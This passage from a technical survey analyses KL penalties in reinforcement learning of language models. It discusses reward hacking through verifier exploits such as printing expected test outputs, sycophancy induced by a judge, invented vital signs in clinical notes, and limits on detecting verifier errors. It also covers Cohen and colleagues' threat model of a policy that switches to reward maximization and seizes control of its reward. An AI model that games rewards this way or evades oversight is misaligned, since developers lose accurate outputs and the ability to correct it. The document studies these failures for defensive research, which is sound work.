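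"Coin A" means a coin that lands heads with probability A, and the plus and minus signs mark distributions conditioned on correct and incorrect answers, respectively. Only the middle term penalizes changes in the proportions among correct answers. The coin term penalizes any increase in accuracy, and the last term penalizes changes in the proportions among wrong answers.

The proposed method, CoKL, keeps only the KL divergence between the two sets of correct answers. Its objective is

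q − β·KL(π_ref⁺‖π⁺).

The objective's highest possible value is 1. At any positive β, a policy reaches it only if it is always correct and keeps the reference's proportions among correct answers. The optimum is therefore the filtered model, whereas under a full KL penalty in either direction the optimal policy still gives some wrong answers.

CoKL therefore changes the target. In experiments on training models for new tasks while preserving old skills, it balanced learning and retention better than existing penalties. Its advantage over a full penalty isn't evidence for either direction of KL, because conditioning the reverse KL on correct answers would give the same optimum.

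### What the comparisons show about reverse KL

The SQL results are weak evidence about the effect of the KL's direction because the methods differed in their targets as well as their divergences. The forward-KL method gave no reward on mastered prompts, so the best policy on them reproduced the reference's correct answers. It applied no penalty on the other prompts, so the best policy on them was not unique. The reverse-KL baseline seems to have used an ordinary penalty without this split.

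The penalties also differed in strength. With both weights at 0.01, the Jensen–Shannon method had a pass@16 of 68.1% on Bird, compared with 71.8% for the reverse KL. It did slightly better than the reverse KL only when its own weight was 0.2. A more direct test would apply the reverse KL to the same mastered prompts and adjust each weight until the penalties were equally strong.

Li and colleagues also tried α-divergences, a family that runs from the reverse KL to the forward KL. As they moved toward the forward KL, Pass@16 on Spider rose from 80.1% to 82.5%, then to 83.6%, and reached 85.7% with the forward KL itself. This trend supports their view, although the same penalty weight may not constrain the policy equally under every divergence.

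#### Fitting the same target in different ways

Kruszewski and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison because they keep the target fixed. Their target is the filtered model π_f, and they change only the α-divergence used to fit the policy to it. In their notation, α near 0 gives the forward KL and α near 1 gives the reverse KL, the opposite order to that of Li and colleagues. Training uses the following score in place of the reward:

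score(y) = min((π_f(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1, 10).

A wrong proof always scores −1, because its probability under π_f is zero. Suppose the policy produces one correct proof one-sixteenth as often as π_f does, and another 16 times as often. At α = 0.25, the first scores 7 and the second scores −0.875, almost as low as a wrong proof. At α = 0.999, they score about 0.003 and −0.003. All correct proofs then have nearly the same score, so training is close to maximizing reward alone.

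The run with α = 0.25 had the highest pass@256 of all the methods and still improved pass@1 considerably over the base model. Runs with α of at least 0.995 matched the pass@1 of standard reinforcement learning, usually with better coverage. Models that used a wider range of proof steps and existing theorems generally had a higher pass@256 and a lower pass@1.

These results show that the choice of fit matters in practice, even when the target preserves every correct proof. They are less informative about the usual penalty, since the high-α runs barely pull the policy toward the reference's proportions. The GRPO run at β = 0.1 is a better comparison. On a problem that the reference solves at least 1% of the time, the optimum at that β errs less than 0.5% of the time, so the run's target is nearly the filtered model. The run with α = 0.25 did better than the GRPO run at both small and large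 k.

Kruszewski and colleagues point out that two explanations remain. A network that can't represent the target may have a different best fit under each divergence, or the divergences may make training follow different paths. They suggest raising α gradually during training to see whether the early emphasis on coverage has a lasting effect. Training was unstable at low values of α until they capped the score at 10. The evidence comes from one model and one kind of task.

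#### Two measures of drift

*ARMOR* contains a different kind of evidence for mode-seeking. After 100 steps of continued training, Huang and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the policy and the reference in both directions. Raising β greatly reduced the reverse KL, but the forward KL fell much more slowly. They conclude that the policy had dropped parts of the reference distribution, a loss that the reverse KL barely penalizes.

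A large forward KL doesn't by itself mean that correct solutions have disappeared, because it also rises when the policy stops making the reference's mistakes. For a problem that the reference solves half the time, the exact optima are:

| β | Acceptance rate | Reverse KL from the reference, in nats | Forward KL from the reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.69 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

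At β = 0.1, the forward KL is large even though the optimum keeps all correct solutions in the same proportions as the reference policy. Raising β to 1 shrinks the forward KL much more than the reverse KL, the opposite of what *ARMOR* reports. So the trained policies did not behave like the optima in this example. This fits the earlier finding that training does very little to restore answers a policy no longer samples.

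The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the penalty's direction. Its main runs used the K3 estimator, whose token-level gradient is that of the forward KL. Runs with K2, whose token-level gradient is that of the reverse KL, showed the same trade-off between instability and stagnation, so switching the direction of the KL in the token-level gradient made little difference.

*ARMOR* removes the penalty and adds one correct answer from the reference to each group of samples. It also computes updates as if the samples came from a mixture of the policy and the reference. The objective is again reward alone, so the method changes how training proceeds but not its target. With this method, accuracy on AIME24 kept improving where the DAPO baseline's declined.

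#### Evidence in favor of reverse KL

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, keep the reverse KL but change the token-level penalty discussed earlier so that it counts each token's effect on later ones. Their method gives token i the weight

advantage − β·Σ log(π(token j)/π_ref(token j)), summed over token i and all later tokens j.

If a token's own log ratio is 0.1 and the later ones add up to 4.9, the token receives a penalty of 5β instead of 0.1β. The method adds this penalty after GRPO has normalized the rewards. Adding it earlier would rescale the penalty along with the reward and give every token in an answer the same share.

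In the main large-model experiment on mathematics, the method improved pass@16. It also kept entropy higher and the policy closer to the reference than the usual GRPO penalties did. Coverage can therefore improve under a reverse-KL penalty. The method changes the gradient to match the stated penalty more closely, which affects both the path of training and where it settles. But Zhang and Ba got better results from the token-level penalty in their experiments, so it isn't clear which version works better in general.

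Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, also defend the reverse KL, though they agree that it limits exploration. They argue that removing the penalty leads to overfitting or reward hacking, and that replacing it with a forward KL spreads probability over useless text and does little to improve pass@1. The evidence on removing the penalty is mixed. The SQL models gained 16 to 18 points in greedy accuracy on Bird without a penalty, but *ARMOR* found that accuracy fell when training without one continued longer.

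*SAGE* repeats a theorem from earlier work that reinforcement learning with a reverse-KL penalty can't raise a correct answer to a noticeable probability if the reference almost never produces it. The theorem applies to training with a limited number of samples and isn't true of the exact optimum. If the reference solves a problem 1% of the time, the optimum can make each correct answer up to 100 times more likely. An answer's probability could then rise from 0.05% to almost 5%, but only if training samples that answer often enough to reward it.

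The proposed solution multiplies the reference by a positive guide function g(y) before computing the penalty. The optimum is then proportional to

g(y)·π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

This has the same effect on the optimum as adding β·log g(y) to the reward, so *SAGE* changes the target while keeping the reverse KL. Raising a correct answer's probability from 0.1% to above 1%, for example, requires its g to be more than ten times the average g under the ordinary trained policy.

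In practice, nobody knows in advance which rare answers are correct, so Lee and colleagues base the guide on the model's own uncertainty. One version favors unlikely tokens, and another favors points where many continuations are plausible. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method improved both pass@1 and pass@256 with three different training algorithms, and the second version had the best average results with GRPO. The guide can change as the policy changes, so the target may also change during training.

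### Making good outputs equally likely

GX-Chen and colleagues choose the target more directly. Their anchored reward, described earlier for correct answers with equal rewards, is called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). In its general form, it covers every output whose reward reaches a threshold τ, even if the rewards differ. With z as the anchor, the new reward is

r(y), if r(y) is below τ;

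r(z) + β·log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)), if r(y) is at least τ.

In the closed form, every good output then has the same weight, π_ref(z)·exp(r(z)/β).

Suppose the reference produces one good answer with probability 0.18 and another with probability 0.02, and is wrong the rest of the time. The rewards are 0.9 for the common answer, 1 for the rare one and 0 for a wrong one. With τ = 0.9, the common answer is the anchor. MARA leaves its reward at 0.9 and gives the rare answer a reward of 0.9 + β·ln 9:

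| β | Ordinary optimum: common, rare | MARA reward for the rare answer | MARA optimum: common, rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77, 0.23 | 1.12 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004, 0.9996 | 0.92 | 0.50, 0.50 |

At β = 0.01, the ordinary optimum would produce the rare answer almost every time, so MARA balances the result by lowering that answer's reward from 1 to 0.92. The method thus corrects both causes of imbalance, but it ignores any difference in quality above the threshold.

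*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* adds a KL penalty to its remedy, which divides each reward by the outcome's probability. The resulting policy lies between the reference distribution and one proportional to reward, depending on β. For two equally correct answers with reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the policy assigns probabilities of about 0.67 and 0.33 when β = 1. MARA would make them equal at any positive β.

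#### Results on a chat model

A chat model usually gives each user one reply, but variety can matter across users and in creative work. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, using a learned reward model. They had no fixed threshold for a good reply, so they took one from the upper part of each batch's rewards. Their baselines were GRPO and RLOO, an algorithm that compares each reward with the average of the others in its group. They then scored the replies to a separate set of prompts with a different reward model and measured diversity in several ways:

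| Model | Training reward | Separate reward | Word-sequence diversity | Semantic diversity | Distinct kinds of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

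MARA had nearly the same training reward as RLOO and a higher score from the separate reward model. The evidence on diversity is less clear, because word sequences became more varied but replies were closer in meaning than the base model's under every method. MARA also produced more distinct kinds of reply than RLOO, but the standard errors are about 0.25, so the increase is uncertain for the reverse-KL version and more convincing for the forward-KL version. There was no forward-KL run with the reward left unchanged, so it is unknown how much of the forward-KL version's increase came from the penalty's direction.

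#### Results on chemistry models

Drug discovery has a greater need for variety, because a promising molecule may fail in later tests. Here GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for models that generate molecules. The reward combined how strongly a molecule should bind to its target with how easily chemists could make it. Each run could evaluate only a fixed number of molecules. The table gives the average number of different high-reward molecules over five runs, plus or minus one standard deviation:

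| Task and minimum reward | REINVENT | With MARA |
|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 0.80 | 6,569 ± 186 | 6,834 ± 78 |
| SYNTH, 0.85 | 1,614 ± 407 | 1,796 ± 210 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.80 | 5,433 ± 184 | 5,635 ± 249 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.85 | 1,098 ± 88 | 1,235 ± 130 |

The average rose by about 4% at the lower reward threshold and by 11% to 12% at the higher one, but only two of the four increases were statistically significant. At the higher threshold, MARA also needed fewer evaluations to find good molecules.

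Although MARA found more molecules, the number of structurally different groups among them fell from 67 to 59 on SYNTH at the lower threshold and hardly changed in the other cases. MARA makes individual outputs equally likely, so a structural family with many good members still has more probability than one with few. A developer who wants equal coverage of families would have to define them and reward each family as a whole.

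## What the optimum does when the reward is wrong

The closed form applies to whatever reward the developer supplies, so it also gives the optimum for a mistaken reward. Suppose 30% of the reference's outputs solve a programming problem and another 1% are exploits. The exploits pass the tests without solving the problem, for instance by printing the expected results. The verifier gives both a reward of 1 and everything else a reward of 0. Because correct answers and exploits get the same reward, correct answers stay 30 times as common as exploits at every β. As β approaches zero, correct answers approach 96.8% of outputs and exploits approach 0.01/0.31, or 3.2%, about three times their starting rate.

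If the verifier accepts every correct answer, π* is at least as accurate as the reference on each training prompt, because π* never lowers the probability of an accepted output. But a high acceptance rate is poor evidence of accuracy on hard problems. If the reference produces a correct answer with probability 0.001 and an exploit with probability 0.01, then at small β nearly all of π*'s outputs pass, but about 91% of them are exploits.

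A verifier that also rejects some correct answers can make the optimum less accurate than the reference. Suppose the reference gives a total probability of 0.01 to correct answers that the verifier accepts, 0.02 to exploits that it accepts, and 0.50 to correct answers that it rejects, perhaps because of their formatting. Accuracy then falls from 51% to about 33% as β approaches zero.

### Exploits that score slightly higher

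The outcome is much worse if the exploit scores above a correct answer. The table returns to the first example and compares an exploit reward of 1 with one of 1.1:

| β | Exploits, if they score 1 | Exploits, if they score 1.1 | Correct answers, if exploits score 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 8.3% | 92% |
| 0.03 | 3.2% | 48% | 52% |
| 0.02 | 3.2% | 83% | 17% |
| 0.01 | 3.2% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

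With the higher score, exploits become more likely than correct answers once β falls below 0.1/ln 30, or about 0.029. At β = 0.02, the optimum is already less accurate than the reference. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses the same odds to explain reward hacking, in which a policy earns high rewards from outputs that its developer doesn't want. The order of the scores matters more than the size of the error. An exploit that deserves 0 but scores 0.9 disappears as β approaches 0, because correct answers still score higher.

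If the measured reward is within δ of the true reward on every output, the true expected reward of the optimum π* is at most 2δ below the reference's. This is because π* has at least as high an expected measured reward as the reference, and each of these expectations is off by at most δ. Testing typical outputs can't establish such a bound, since it may miss large errors on rare ones.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyze this case. In their model, the reference produces bad outputs with a small total probability ε, and a judge overrates them so that they score γ above good ones. Bad outputs make up more than half of the optimum when

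β < γ/log((1 − ε)/ε).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.022. If the bad outputs are truly worth 1 less than the good ones, the judge's mean squared error on reference samples is only 0.012, so the judge looks accurate before training.

They also computed the exact optimum for a real language model, Qwen3.8-27B, on trivia questions where the user had stated a belief in a wrong answer. They allowed only two outputs, the correct answer and the user's, so this required no training. The original model chose the user's answer 3.1% of the time. With a judge that rewarded agreement with the user, the optimum at β = 0.25 (the paper writes 4, because its β is the inverse) chose it 37.7% of the time. Imperfect training can't explain the increase, because this is π* itself.

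### What a verifier's feedback can't distinguish

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a developer cannot detect such errors during training from the verifier's feedback alone. They assume a fixed 0-or-1 verifier that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones, and training that follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate.

If a verifier accepts two groups of answers and only one group is correct, it returns the same rewards whichever group that is. Training therefore produces the same samples, updates and final policy in both cases. A monitor that uses only this record must classify each accepted answer the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. For the same reason, no correction based only on this record can guarantee fewer errors without also risking fewer correct answers.

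This is a worst-case result. A developer who reads some of the answers, or who knows what a real solution must contain, has information that can rule out one of the worlds. The KL penalty doesn't add this information, because it depends only on the policy and the reference. It pulls the policy toward the reference's proportions, which also preserves the share of exploits.

Moya and colleagues also analyze a separate penalty that acts directly on drift between two accepted answers. Let e be the current log-odds between the answers minus their log-odds under the reference. Subtracting (λ/2)·e² from the objective makes e change at the rate

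b − λ·a·e,

where b is the drift that the verifier's reward causes and a measures how strongly the model's weights affect e. The second term opposes the drift. If a and b stay constant, e settles at b/(λa), so some drift remains. This penalty can also increase errors. If the policy has come to favor the correct answer more than the reference did, restoring the reference's odds makes the wrong answer more likely.

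Training on reward alone can raise or lower the odds of an exploit relative to a correct answer. Under the softmax dynamics described earlier, when two answers are both accepted, the ratio of the more common one to the less common one grows. An exploit that starts at 0.01 when the correct answer starts at 0.30 therefore ends up rarer than it is under π*, but it ends up more common than under π* if it starts out more common than the correct answer. A real network can behave differently, because a weight change that favors correct answers over rejected ones may favor exploits even more.

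In one language-model experiment, the model had to replace digits according to rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so copying it was an exploit. Qwen2-0.5B was first fine-tuned on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% exploits and 40% answers that the verifier rejects. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the model passed the verifier on 99.4% of test attempts but was correct on only 2.2%. The exact optimum on the training prompts could not have lost accuracy, because this verifier accepts every correct answer. The drop in accuracy therefore came from training or from how the model generalized.

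The proposed remedy adds audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. Each update also lowers the probability of the errors the audits found, leaving out any part of this correction that would change how fast acceptance grows. Accuracy reached 97.2% when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% when a quarter were.

Audits of the reference's typical outputs can miss errors that become common only after training. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead propose envelope sampling. They find the highest probability each output could have under the optimum for any reward close to the judge's, then choose outputs to label in proportion to those probabilities. In the trivia experiment, they replaced the judge's score with the true one wherever they had a label. After 256 labels, the optimum's error rate was still above 33% when the labeled outputs were sampled from the reference,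 compared with 2.1% when they were sampled from the envelope.

A second experiment trained a model to write clinical notes, using DPO and a judge that scored notes for completeness. This scoring favored notes with invented vital signs. Before training, the researchers had a language model rewrite the judge's instructions after seeing eight labeled notes. The share of notes with at least three invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% when the eight notes came from the reference, and fell to 1.0% when they came from the envelope. The labels came from another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, rather than from physicians, so the result shows better agreement with that model but not necessarily better notes.

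### How much a KL limit guarantees

Even when nobody knows which outputs are bad, a small KL divergence limits how much more common they can become. Pinsker's inequality holds for any event E, such as "the output is an exploit":

|π(E) − π_ref(E)| ≤ √(KL(π‖π_ref)/2).

The proof has two steps. First, sorting outputs into "E" and "not E" discards detail, so it cannot increase the KL divergence. Second, the KL divergence between the two resulting distributions is at least twice the square of the difference between their probabilities of E.

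A divergence of 0.02 nats therefore limits the change to ten percentage points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, which is no restriction. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 or 10 nats in their style experiments. Moya and colleagues show that exact gradient ascent on the penalized objective, starting from the reference, keeps the KL divergence below (1 − A)/β, where A is the reference's acceptance rate. In the first example, that is 6.9 nats at β = 0.1, which is above 2 nats, so the two bounds together don't restrict the change.

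Pinsker's inequality is also loose for rare events. The two-coin formula gives the exact limit. With a budget of 0.5 nats, Pinsker allows any event to gain 50 percentage points, but an event with a reference probability of 1% can reach only about 22%. An event with a reference probability of one in a million can reach about 5%. That is still 50,000 times its reference probability, which could do great harm if the event is serious enough. Making the same event certain would take 13.8 nats.

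### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the case where some rare outputs have enormous rewards. They write the measured reward as the true value plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They show that if the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, some policies have an arbitrarily high expected measured reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

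Suppose the reference policy produces rewards above t with probability 1/t³ for large t. A policy that produces rewards above 1,000 in 1% of cases, and otherwise follows the reference, raises expected reward by at least about 10 with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that instead produces rewards above a million once in 100,000 cases gains at least as much with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the huge rewards come from errors and the true value is light-tailed, the expected true value barely changes, because the policy behaves almost exactly like the reference.

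The closed form doesn't apply here, since Z is infinite at every β and the objective has no maximum. Capping the length of outputs bounds the rewards and restores the optimum, but π* may then be far from the reference. For example, suppose one output has a reference probability of one in a billion and a reward of 1,000, while all others have a reward near 0. π* gives that output more than half of the probability whenever β is below about 48. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their low-KL policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that the training process determines which kind a developer gets. They consider the failure more likely when a developer holds the KL divergence at a fixed target, because the policy can then improve its score by giving up ordinary quality to make rare exploits more extreme.

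Light-tailed errors can be harmless. If the true value V and the error X are independent under the reference, the weight exp((V + X)/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β). The optimum then raises the expected true value exactly as much as it would with a perfect reward, though its KL divergence from the reference is larger. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V is also unbounded, the expected true value grows without limit as β approaches zero.

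Independence is a strong assumption, and they expect it to fail in practice. In their counterexample, the true value V is a standard Gaussian, and the error is Gaussian with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. Very high measured rewards therefore come almost entirely from outputs with V in that range. They state that the true value tends to 0 as selection for high reward increases. Direct calculation gives a limit of 1, because a higher V still adds to the measured reward within the range. The true value stops rising in either case.

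Kwa and colleagues also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. Starling 7B-alpha's rewards for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly Gaussian. A search for high-scoring token sequences found none that would let a policy gain much reward with little KL divergence. Using the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out worse cases. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that true reward eventually falls as a policy is optimized against a learned reward model. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because error and true value are dependent, rather than because of heavy tails.

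A bounded reward, such as a 0-or-1 verifier, prevents the unbounded gains. But bounding a reward can introduce its own error. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a trading system whose reward stopped at a floor would treat large and ruinous losses alike.

Another option is to change the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, limit the Rényi divergence,

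D_α(π‖π_ref) = (1/(α − 1))·log Σ π(y)·(π(y)/π_ref(y))^(α−1), with α > 1.

It penalizes large probability ratios more heavily than the KL divergence does. With α = 2, the policy that cost 0.0003 nats above costs about 18. When the limit is tight enough to matter, the optimum is proportional to

π_ref(y)·max(r(y) − t, 0)^(1/(α−1)),

where the limit determines the threshold t. The weight grows as a power of the reward instead of exponentially. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi limit keeps the gain in measured reward finite when the chance of a reward above x falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to constants, for some positive θ. This covers many heavy tails but not power laws such as 1/t³.

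In experiments, measured and true reward agreed better under higher-order Rényi penalties than under the KL penalty. The experiments used rewards deliberately made heavy-tailed, because common reward models looked light-tailed on ordinary prompts. The theorem limits only the measured reward, so it doesn't guarantee that true value improves. The Rényi penalty also doesn't remove a verifier's errors, since exploits that receive the same reward as correct answers stay in the same proportion to them as under the reference policy.

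### A reference that only imitates people

The arguments so far assume that the reference is safe. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that the reference is usually a learned prediction of what trusted people would do. Training the predictor keeps KL(people‖reference) small, and the penalty keeps KL(policy‖reference) small, but neither controls KL(policy‖people). If people never take some action and the reference gives it a probability of 1%, this adds only about 0.01 nats to KL(people‖reference). A policy identical to the reference then has zero penalty but infinite KL(policy‖people).

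Their main theorem concerns an idealized Bayesian predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives shorter programs more weight. Each program that predicts human behavior has a slightly longer variant that makes the same predictions until some event first happens, then switches to maximizing reward. Data from before the event cannot distinguish the two. If the switch adds Δ bits to the program, the predictor gives the longer program at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the shorter one. A policy that makes the switch therefore has a KL divergence from the predictor of at most about Δ bits (0.69Δ nats), however long it then acts.

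More data helps only slightly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. The argument becomes a safety concern if near-maximal reward also requires bad behavior and the policy is capable enough to find it. Cohen and colleagues support the first premise with earlier work on reward-maximizing agents that seize control of their own reward.

The theorem gives no numerical value for Δ. A program that describes the reward and searches for good plans might take hundreds or thousands of bits, far more than the 10 nats (about 14 bits) that a developer might allow for one answer. But a long-running agent has a larger total budget. At 0.01 nats per token, it reaches 1,000 nats over 100,000 tokens.

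One experiment tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral. The policy played a teacher, and its reward was the positive sentiment of a simulated student's replies. The policy's design capped the total KL divergence over each 256-token conversation at 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the policy learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. The policy used much of its allowed KL divergence on the first few silences, after which the base model predicted more silence. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the base model's conversations better than the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time, and better than the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time.

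The closed form helps explain the result. A policy that always produces outputs from a set with reference probability A has a KL divergence from the reference of at least −log A, so a KL budget of 10 nats is enough to always do something that the reference does in one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with silence in even one in 22,000 of the real conversations behind the training data.

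Sentiment is a crude reward, and a better one would not favor silence, but the experiment was meant to test whether the penalty protects against a flawed reward. Cohen and colleagues concede more important limits. Their predictor is uncomputable, current models only loosely resemble it, and the experiment didn't test the claim that reward-maximizing policies are generally simple, since silence is simple for other reasons.

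Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it. If the set contains the true model, the reference never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted people do, so a KL limit relative to it is at least as strict as one relative to the people. The probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. Nobody has a practical way to build such a reference for a language model. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to rely on one when a mistake could be catastrophic, because every model in the ensemble might miss the same possibility.
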